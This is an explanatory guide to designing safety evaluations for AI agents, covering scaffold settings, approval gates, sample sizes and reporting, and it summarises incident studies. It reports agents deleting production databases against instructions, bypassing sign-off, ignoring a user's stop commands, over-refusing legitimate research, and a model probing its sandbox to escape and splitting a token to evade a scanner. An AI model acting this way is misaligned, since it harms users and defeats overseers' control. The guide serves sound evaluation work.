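Scaffold depth and autonomy are separate variables. An agent that writes a long plan and reviews every call can still need a person's permission before it deletes anything, while an agent with no plan can delete records on its first call if nobody has limited its access.

Suppose the agent in the customer-records task deletes protected records at these rates:

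| Scaffold | No approval needed | Manager approves each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 40% | 20% |
| Planning step | 25% | 15% |

A tester who compared the plain loop without approval to the planning agent with approval would see harm fall by 25 percentage points. Planning alone reduces harm by 15 points without approval and by only 5 with it, because the manager would have stopped some of the same deletions anyway. Every arm of the test therefore needs the same approval gates, tools and step limits, preferably those the agent will have in practice.

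### The settings to fix

| Setting | What to fix before the first run | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The full list, including any tool that runs code | A code tool may let the agent delete records without a delete tool |
| Write access | The records, files and accounts the agent can change | A read-only agent can't delete records, however badly it plans |
| Network access | None, a list of permitted sites, or the open internet | An agent with no route out can't send data to an outsider |
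| Credentials | Every key or password within reach, and all that it permits | A key may allow more than its owner realises |
| Step and time limits | Tool actions, planning turns and minutes, each counted separately | A short limit can hide harm that takes many attempts |
| Approval gates | Which calls need approval, who gives it and what that person sees | An approver who agrees to everything prevents nothing |
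| Stopping and asking | Whether the agent can ask or decline, and how a user can interrupt it | An agent that can't ask has to guess or give up |
| Reversibility | Backups, recycle bins and delays before an action takes effect | The same deletion may be permanent in one environment and temporary in another |

Testers should test these settings, because they may not work as described. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 695 publicly documented incidents, several of which involved a safeguard that failed. In one, a Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing domains but also permitted destructive actions on the database.

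Amazon's Kiro agent similarly bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another case, a user watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. She lost more than 200 messages.

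A tester should list an action as forbidden only if the program blocks it, and should record instructions in the prompt as prompt wording, not as permission settings. An agent can violate such instructions. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a production database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes.

### What the incident study shows about autonomy

Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into 12 failure modes, such as doing more than the user asked or leaving the user no way to undo an action. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, and all 12 failure modes occurred in both groups.

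Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but doesn't prevent failure. When a person checks each output, the failure is often a false statement that the person can dispute, whereas an agent working alone may already have changed a file or charged a card. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

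These incidents can't show whether lower autonomy changes the rate of harm, because the repositories record failures but not the runs in which nothing went wrong. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots that gave false information, a different kind of harm from a destructive tool call. The researchers also developed the categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents, which they acknowledge may partly explain why the high-autonomy ones needed no new category.

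Of the 60 incidents in which a person could see the failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. This is consistent with autonomous agents leaving people less time to intervene, though press coverage and the recent date of most high-autonomy cases could also affect the count. The study's two autonomy groups are also so broad that an agent that waits for approval of its plan and one that reports only after finishing both count as highly autonomous.

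### Levels of autonomy and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the customer-records task might run |
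|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent share the work, and the manager can edit the plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the manager for feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the manager only when it needs credentials, is stuck or wants to take a consequential action |
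| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the manager can only read the log or shut it down |

The essay separates autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended, while one with many tools may have to consult its user constantly. Oversight of the same planning step can also vary. At level 3, the user reviews the plan and can ask for changes, but at level 4, the agent displays the plan and continues without waiting for feedback.

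The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it stays within that level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Adding a tool that can change a database would require a renewal. Adding a planning step presumably would too, because it changes the prompts.

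The essay suggests running an agent first without help, then with more and more user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate, and basing its autonomy level on the least involvement needed. But this partly measures how much help the agent needs, which is different from whether it asks before acting. An agent that never asks before deleting records, and often deletes the wrong ones, might need a lot of help to reach the success rate. It would then get a low autonomy level even though it acts without permission.

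A level also leaves most of the configuration open, including the tools, credentials, network access, step limit and what the approver sees. At level 4, the user can choose in advance which actions need approval, so one agent might ask before every deletion and another only when it reaches a login page. A level 5 agent in a sealed simulation may be much less dangerous than a level 4 agent with the password to a live database. A tester can use the level as a summary, but another tester would need the full configuration to repeat the experiment.

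### Counting how often an agent needs approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of how much an agent depends on human approval. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals each:

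TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 10 |
| 5 | No | 6 |

The load is 0 + 1 + 3 + 10 = 14. TCR@0 is 20%, TCR@1 is 40%, TCR@3 is 60%, and the rate with unlimited approvals is 80%. The load leaves out the six approvals in the failed task because Kolluri and colleagues expect a person to reject some of those calls and abandon the run. A real manager would still have to handle some of the requests, so a tester should report approvals in failed runs separately.

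The researchers applied these measures to four agents on *AgentDojo*. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call. The second, Basic-IFC, used information-flow control, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks where it goes. This agent needed approval only when a call broke a rule about those labels, for example when untrusted text might have influenced a payment. The third, FIDES, could also hide untrusted text from the planning model.

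The fourth, Prudentia, gave the model the rules and had it use a planning tool before it opened untrusted text. The model could also ask the user to endorse a whole document as trustworthy. The table gives the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged over five repetitions.

| Agent | Human-in-the-loop load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
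| Basic-IFC | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. A planning step may therefore reduce how often an agent has to interrupt its user, even if its permissions stay the same. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from planning, because Prudentia also added the information about the rules and the option to endorse documents.

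Endorsement can save many approvals. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email contains a planted instruction that the user overlooks, that one mistake removes the check on every call that follows. The *AgentDojo* results don't measure this risk, because the researchers counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed a person would catch any injected action. Both measures count interruptions, so a tester still has to measure harm separately.

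### Letting the agent stop or ask

An agent that notices a missing fact may have no good way to respond. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that benchmarks encourage agents to proceed when they should pause, an incentive it calls "compliance bias". In one database benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks it. The paper also cites an observation that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a credit card number.

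However, some benchmarks reward doing nothing. The paper cites a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, the customer-service test. In each of these examples, the scoring doesn't check whether acting or stopping was justified.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on simulated personnel and server-management tasks. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked necessary information, couldn't confirm the state of the system or had no authorization. In 24 matched scenarios, the user supplied what was missing. They compared an agent without special instructions, an agent prompted to pause in hazardous cases, and an agent with a program that enforced the pause before a tool call.

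Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, then the share of authorized ones in which it acted.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction to pause | Enforced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
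| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the instruction to pause, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorized actions. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which the model keeps asking for confirmation that the user has already given. A tester who used only hazardous scenarios would have seen a 30-point improvement in safety and missed the loss of nearly all useful work.

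The paper describes compliance bias as universal, but Claude Opus 4.6 declined most authorized actions even without the instruction. That model seems to have trouble recognizing when an action is authorized, rather than a general tendency to proceed. The enforced pause gave the best safety result for every model, though it made Llama less useful. Each authorized scenario accounts for 4.2 points, so small differences in usefulness mean little.

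For the customer-records task, a tester could write one version in which the manager has confirmed the legal holds and one in which nobody has. The agent should get credit for deleting the records in the first and for asking in the second. If adding a planning step makes the agent ask more often in both versions, it has become more hesitant but no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how agents behave when there is no user to ask. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while doing simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the work would change the model itself, and whether the agent worked with a user or alone. They also ran the interactive scenarios with reasoning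 turned on and off.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any condition. An automated judge flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Reasoning slightly reduced refusals by the Opus model and made little difference for Sonnet. Refusal rates varied with the purpose of the research and the activity, but showed no clear pattern by reasoning mode or autonomy.

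The study found no confirmed sabotage in any condition, and the tasks the models refused were mostly legitimate research, so this result doesn't show whether autonomy affects harm. The autonomous agents ran without reasoning and only on safety research tasks, so the study can't show whether reasoning has a different effect when an agent works alone.

The autonomous agents also had a different prompt and a tool for reporting that they had finished. Both Claude models often called this tool without attempting the task. If an agent stopped without calling it, the simulator sent a reminder to continue. The models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and complied after two or three reminders. Testers measuring refusals should therefore treat automatic reminders as part of the configuration.

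The simulator could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again after a refusal, so the refusal rate depends on which branches count. If an agent refuses on two branches and complies on the third, its refusal rate is 0% if only the last branch counts, 67% if all three are averaged, and 100% if any refusal counts. All arms of the experiment need to use the same counting rule.

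### Long runs and live internet access

Step and time limits matter because an agent may fail many times before it causes harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for very long periods. The model ran in a sandbox meant to restrict what it could reach. OpenAI told it to post the results of one programming task only to Slack, but the task's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the submission.

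Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A test with a 30-minute limit would have recorded no breach by the new model either. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 18% over 20 attempts and 87% over 200. Real attempts aren't independent, but a test that is much shorter than normal use may still miss most of the risk.

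In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it at runtime, writing in its reasoning that it did this to avoid the scanner. OpenAI concludes that a system that checks each action separately can miss the purpose of a sequence of actions. A human approver who sees one call at a time could also miss it.

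OpenAI paused access and then added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it until the user decides whether to continue. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't report rates, and because it made several changes at once, the replay results don't isolate the monitor's contribution.

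One of the missed actions shows how a configuration can change during a run. The model started a second coding session with a setting called "yolo", which turns off approval prompts, although the task didn't require that setting. An approval gate on the first agent may therefore not cover an agent it starts, so testers should check whether restrictions carry over.

AISI's tests in July 2026 were configured differently, with agents given live internet access while they attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's breakdown of 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Willison (2026), the safety filters were off. The technical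 paper he quotes states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of runs, with a rough 95% interval of 5% to 14% if the runs are independent. This rate counts runs rather than the 19 actions, because some runs had more than one. It combines several models, so it isn't an estimate for Mythos 5 or any other single model. It applies even less to ordinary office agents, which have different tasks and usually run with safety filters on.

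These tests show that agents with this much access sometimes act against outsiders, but they don't show how much the internet access or the missing filters contributed. To find out, a tester could give the agents a simulated internet with the same apparent targets and vary one setting at a time, which would also be safer. An emergency stop can't help until someone notices a problem. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't discover it until 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers. The team then contained the incident within about an hour.

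### Approval gates and approval fatigue

The value of an approval gate depends partly on who approves. If the manager wants customer records destroyed before an audit, he will approve the deletions, so the gate does nothing against misuse. If he has forgotten the retention policy, he will probably approve them too, unless the request includes the policy. The gate is most useful against prompt injection, because he has no reason to approve an email that sends the database to a stranger. A records officer with no stake in the outcome could help in all three cases.

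In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without human approval after someone phrased the request as routine administration. An approval step would have given a person the chance to object, though the request might have looked routine to them too.

People may also stop reading the requests if there are too many. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on security prompts for this effect, known as confirmation fatigue, but did not measure it themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. The incident study includes a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver, after months of using Autopilot, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged. That case shows attention lapsing under automation, but the driver was supervising a car, not answering approval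 requests. None of these sources measures how quickly people become careless when approving an agent's actions.

The number of approval gates an agent should have depends on how much frequent requests reduce the manager's attention. Suppose an agent without gates causes harm in 40% of runs. A gate on every tool call covers all harmful actions, but the manager is tired of requests and rejects only half of the harmful actions, so the harm rate is 20%. A gate on only deletions and outgoing email covers 90% of harmful actions, and the manager, who sees fewer requests and is more attentive, rejects 80% of those. The harm rate is then 40% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 11%. If the manager stayed equally attentive with a gate on every call, the harm rate would be 8%, and gating every call would be better.

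A tester can measure this with real approvers by mixing known harmful requests into harmless ones and randomly assigning people to see few requests or many. The tester then records what share of the harmful requests people reject, which shows how well the approval step works, and what share of the harmless ones they reject by mistake. The sessions should be long enough for people to get used to approving. The tester should also vary what approvers see, since they have much less information to judge by if they see only "delete batch 7 of 12" than if they are told that nobody has checked the records for legal holds.

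If human approvers are too expensive for the whole experiment, two simulated ones can show the range of possible results. The first approves everything, which shows how much harm the agent would cause if people approved every action without reading it. The second knows which actions are harmful and rejects only those, which shows the best result the approval step could achieve. If a planning step lowers harm with the first approver but not with the second, it is preventing harm that a careful person would have caught anyway.

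## A worked evaluation, from sample size to report

Suppose a company wants to know whether its office agent should write a plan, review its own tool calls, or ask the user to approve deletions and outgoing email. It tests every combination of the three, which makes eight arms. All the numbers about this company's agent are invented. Without approval gates, the harm rates are:

| | No reflection | Reflection |
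|---|---|---|
| No planning | 20% | 12% |
| Planning | 26% | 22% |

Reflection lowers the rate of harmful runs by 8 percentage points without planning but by only 4 with it. If the effects of the two steps were additive, the agent with both would cause harm in 20 + 6 − 8 = 18% of runs. It does so in 22%, and the 4-point difference is the interaction. Reflection also prevents a smaller share of harmful runs with planning (about 15%) than without it (40%).

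A tester who reported only reflection's average effect, 6 points, would misstate its effect on both agents. The company would also miss that a planning agent with reflection still causes slightly more harm than the plain loop.

One possible cause is that the reviewer approves any deletion that follows the plan, even if the plan leaves out the retention policy.

Published tests have found interactions too. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated workspaces with two kinds of added guidance, skills and a meta prompt, each switched on or off. The skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, and the meta prompt counteracted the increase. Together they raised task success under the OpenClaw scaffold from 0–8% to 39–63%, depending on the model. Claude Opus had the highest success rate and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, at 23%.

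### How many tasks each arm needs

The company has to choose the number of tasks before it sees any results. For two harm rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent tasks in each arm. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there is no true difference between the arms, the test has about a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists.

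| Difference to detect | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| Fall from 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| Fall from 20% to 12% | about 330 |
| Fall from 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| Fall from 26% to 22% | about 1,800 |
| Interaction of 4 points in the example | about 3,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The interaction needs the most tasks because its estimate includes the random error of four arms instead of two. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can do the calculation for two rates and simulate cases where the same tasks are difficult for both versions.

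The company chooses 900 harmful tasks, 300 for each kind of harm (misuse, prompt injection and unintended harm), and writes a harmless counterpart for each task. If it treated the arms as unrelated samples, its 95% interval for the interaction would run from −1 to 9 points, so it couldn't rule out an interaction of zero.

### Pairing the tasks

Giving every arm the same tasks can reduce this uncertainty at no extra cost. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the plain loop causes harm in 20 and the agent with reflection in 10. The overlap between these two groups determines how precise the comparison is:

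| | Unrelated outcomes | Same tasks tend to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in both arms | 2 | 8 |
| Harm only without reflection | 18 | 12 |
| Harm only with reflection | 8 | 2 |
| Tasks needed to detect the difference | about 200 | about 100 |

The difference is 10 points in both columns, but few tasks in the right-hand column change in the unexpected direction, so the improvement there is less likely to be due to chance. The analysis has to compare each task's two outcomes to benefit from this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard errors of paired comparisons and recommends reporting those errors and the correlation between scores.

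The company can estimate the overlap in a small pilot. If pairing halves the variance in its full test, the interval for the interaction narrows to between 0.3 and 7.7 points. That is enough to conclude that reflection probably helps less when the agent also plans, but not how much less.

Eight arms also allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If none of the arms really differed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 76%. The company therefore names five comparisons in advance: the effect of reflection with and without planning, the effect of planning with and without reflection, and the interaction between the two. It then applies Holm's correction, which *evalci* also uses. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

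*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a method for analyzing all the arms together. The method fits one statistical model to all the scores and accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks and between groups of tasks.

### Why variants of a task don't count separately

It would be cheaper to write 180 tasks and make five versions of each by changing the names and the wording. But an agent that overlooks the retention policy in one version of the customer-records task will probably overlook it in the other four. With m versions of each task and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of runs is worth only this many independent tasks:

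n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 900 runs give only as much information as 300 independent tasks. Without pairing, that would not be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 12%.

The company should therefore calculate its intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all its versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. That paper cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. At 60%, the correct interval would be two and a half times as wide as the reported one.

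Repeated runs of one task raise the same problem, but they are still useful because results can vary a lot between runs. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 50%, 30% and 26% of the same 50 requests in three successive runs. Averaging the three runs reduces that noise, but it can't show how the agent would respond to 50 other requests.

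### When planning makes the run longer

If each tool action has a probability p of causing harm, and the actions are independent, the probability that a run of n actions causes harm at least once is:

H = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 4% risk of causing harm, a run of 10 actions causes harm 33.5% of the time. If reflection halves the risk per action to 2%, the risk for the run falls to 18.3%. But if planning then doubles the run to 20 actions, the risk rises to 33.2%, almost what it was before either change.

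Longer runs could also explain the company's own result for planning. A harm rate of 20% over ten actions implies a risk of about 2.2% per action. At the same risk, a run of 13 or 14 actions would cause harm about 26% of the time. Planning could have raised the harm rate from 20% to 26% just by making runs three or four actions longer, without affecting the agent's judgement. The company should report the number of tool actions per run in each arm, and compare the harm rates over the first ten actions and over the whole run. The whole-run rate matters more for deployment, because users will let the agent finish.

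The formula fails when the risk depends more on the task than on the action. Suppose 10% of tasks contain a trap that gives each action a 40% chance of causing harm, and the other 90% are harmless. The average risk on the first action is still 4%. But the agent causes harm in 9.9% of ten-action runs and 10% of 20-action runs, so doubling the length makes almost no difference. A shared blind spot has the same effect, because an agent that doesn't know about the retention policy at the first deletion won't know about it at the fifth either.

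The risk can also grow during a run, for example when an agent keeps looking for a way around a block. And many actions can't cause harm. If planning adds ten searches and no deletions, the run is longer, but the risk of deleting protected records doesn't have to rise.

To see which case applies, the company can calculate what share of the runs still harmless after each action cause harm on the next one. If this share stays roughly constant, the formula is a reasonable guide. A falling share usually means the vulnerable tasks have already gone wrong.

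### Usefulness, cost and approvals

The next table adds the arms with approval gates, where a simulated user approves or rejects each deletion and outgoing email. The last three columns come from the harmless tasks.

| Planning | Reflection | Gate | Harm | Harmless tasks completed | Model cost per run | Approvals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20% | 80% | $0.20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 26% | 88% | $0.32 | 0 |
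| No | Yes | No | 12% | 76% | $0.30 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 22% | 85% | $0.46 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 12% | 78% | $0.20 | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 17% | 86% | $0.32 | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6% | 75% | $0.30 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 14% | 83% | $0.46 | 3 |

Planning makes the agent both more useful and more harmful. When gates are in place, reflection reduces harm by only 6 points if the agent doesn't plan and 3 points if it does, because gates and reflection stop some of the same calls.

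Approvals cost much more than the model. If each takes the user 30 seconds and an hour of the user's time costs $40, four approvals cost $1.33. For the agent with reflection, each harmless task it completes costs $0.39 without the gate and $2.18 with it (total cost divided by completion rate). The company therefore has a good reason to leave the gate out if the agent is safe enough without it.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

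Whether the agent is safe enough can depend on how the company summarizes the results. Suppose it won't release an agent with a harm rate above 15%. The agent with reflection and no planning has these rates:

| Gate | Misuse | Prompt injection | Unintended harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5% | 23% | 8% | 12% |
| Yes | 5% | 6% | 7% | 6% |

The company would release the agent without a gate if it judged by average harm, but it would have to add the gate if it judged by the worst kind of harm, because injections succeed in 23% of cases.

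The average is more suitable for accidents, if the test tasks resemble the agent's real work. It is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever kind works best and try again. Even with the gate, an injection that succeeds 6% of the time has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The more groups a tester compares, the higher the worst group's measured harm rate tends to be by chance. If ten groups of 30 tasks all had a true harm rate of 12%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 20%. The company should therefore choose the groups in advance and make them large enough. With 300 tasks, the interval around the 23% rate runs from about 18% to 28%, entirely above the limit.

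Gringras also warns against combining different tests into one safety score. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.

### Reporting a ladder of scaffold strengths

Evaluations can report results at several levels of scaffolding instead of giving a single score. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluations of autonomous data research report the strength of the scaffold beside the final score. In the paper's experiment, Claude Code chose 10,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images, under five scaffolds with increasing structure. The scores are the resulting model's average on eight benchmarks.

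| Scaffold | Mean score | Range across sessions | Choices based on concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 57% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 51% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 70% |
| Must justify each change with evidence | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 91% |
| Must adapt a published method | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 100% |

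Stronger scaffolds did not reliably give better results. Requiring the agent to justify its changes made its choices much better supported but lowered its score. The strongest scaffold produced the best single result, but its sessions varied so much that its small advantage in the mean is uncertain. Kang and colleagues point out that the two strongest scaffolds each combine several components, so comparing the scaffolds can't show which component mattered.

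This was a test of capability, but the same format suits safety results. The company's ladder might be:

| Scaffold | Harm |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 20% |
| Planning | 26% |
| Planning and reflection | 22% |
| Planning, reflection and approval gate | 14% |

If the company published only the 14%, a customer who turned off the gate and the review to save time would not know that the harm rate would rise to 26%, which is worse than with no scaffolding. The ladder is a good summary, but it leaves out the agent with reflection alone, which did better than the planning agents. The company should therefore publish all eight arms with the ladder.

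### A one-page report

The form below is filled in for the invented evaluation. The intervals assume that pairing halves the variance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the office agent should plan, review its calls or ask for approval |
| Model | Exact version and test dates; same sampling and reasoning settings in every arm |
| Scaffold | Plain loop; plan of up to eight steps; review by the same model before each deletion or email; full prompts attached |
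| Configuration | Tools to search, read, delete and send email; no internet access; limit of 30 tool actions; no backups |
| Tasks | 900 separately written harmful tasks, 300 per kind of harm; 900 harmless counterparts; same tasks in every arm |
| Attacks | Fixed injections, and injections adapted to each arm |
| Scoring | Final database, tool log and mail log; a judge for unclear cases; judge's errors measured separately in each arm |
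| Effect of reflection | −8 points without planning (−10.4 to −5.6); −4 with planning (−6.8 to −1.2) |
| Effect of planning | +6 points without reflection (3.3 to 8.7); +10 with reflection (7.6 to 12.4) |
| Interaction | +4 points (0.3 to 7.7) |
| Lowest harm | Reflection with gate: 6% on average, 7% for the worst kind |
| Usefulness and cost of that agent | 75% of harmless tasks completed; four approvals per run; $2.18 per completed task |
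| Run length | Median and longest number of tool actions in each arm |
| Missing runs | Crashed and unfinished runs in each arm, and results with and without them |
| Departures from the plan | Every change made after testing began, with the reason |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or orchestration |

A reader should also be able to inspect some complete runs from each arm, including runs that the scorer counted as harmless.

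### When to test again

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* recommends repeating safety tests whenever the base model, the system instructions, the tools or the orchestration changes. Orchestration is the part of the program that decides which model call or tool comes next. The tests should also be repeated when permissions change, since the same delete tool can do more damage with access to more records.

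| Change | Example | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | All eight arms, because both steps may work differently |
| Prompt | A new safety sentence in the review prompt | Every arm with that prompt, and an arm with the sentence but no review |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool that runs code | All arms, with new tasks that could use the tool to cause harm |
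| Permissions | The delete tool now reaches a shared drive | The released agent and the plain loop, with tasks on the new files |
| Orchestration | The planner passes its steps to a second model | Every planning arm, with a check of what the second model receives |

The new test should again include the plain loop as the baseline. If the old version of the agent is still available, the company should also rerun it to compare the two versions task by task.

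A small test before release can catch only large changes. Without pairing, detecting a rise in the harm rate from 12% to 22% would take about 220 tasks per arm, and detecting a rise from 12% to 17% would take about 775. If the small test finds no significant change, the company still has to check whether the confidence interval rules out an increase large enough to matter, as in equivalence testing.

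### What official guidance and developers' reports cover

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission says providers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety and security chapter to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the lead drafters expected the chapter to apply to only five to 15 providers. The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

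The chapter covers scaffolds mainly under "model elicitation", which means drawing out a model's full capabilities so that tests don't underestimate them. Appendix 3.2 requires providers to match the elicitation abilities of realistic misusers and the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". A provider that expects customers to build planning agents would therefore have to test the model in a similar scaffold.

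In their reports to the EU's AI Office, providers must describe how they elicited and scored the model and how the scores compare across evaluation settings. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The glossary lists large enough samples, statistical power and varying individual parts of an evaluation as ways to show that a result is valid.

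The retest triggers are similar to the company's. A provider must update its report if a material change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Material changes include new tools, more computing power at run time, and a new use in AI systems. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months.

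However, following these rules wouldn't produce the company's table. They apply to providers of models, and the company is building an agent on someone else's model. They deal with large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a deleted customer database would rarely qualify. They also don't require a provider to test an agent with and without a planning step. A provider could comply by testing the model in one strong scaffold, which helps to show how dangerous the model could be but not which part of the scaffold makes it dangerous. Much of the detail may never become public, because providers only have to publish summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

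Guidance for evaluators concentrates on method. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations step by step, from choosing the objective to debugging, and includes elicitation experiments in the design. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft practices for benchmark evaluations, on which it sought comments until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment also points NIST to research on the reliability of agents.

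NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a separate report on the analysis. The agency warns that common methods may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The company would misstate the uncertainty if it counted five versions of a task as five independent tasks.

*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared what eight developers reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both give the model more chances to succeed, but neither isolates the effect of a planning or review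 step.

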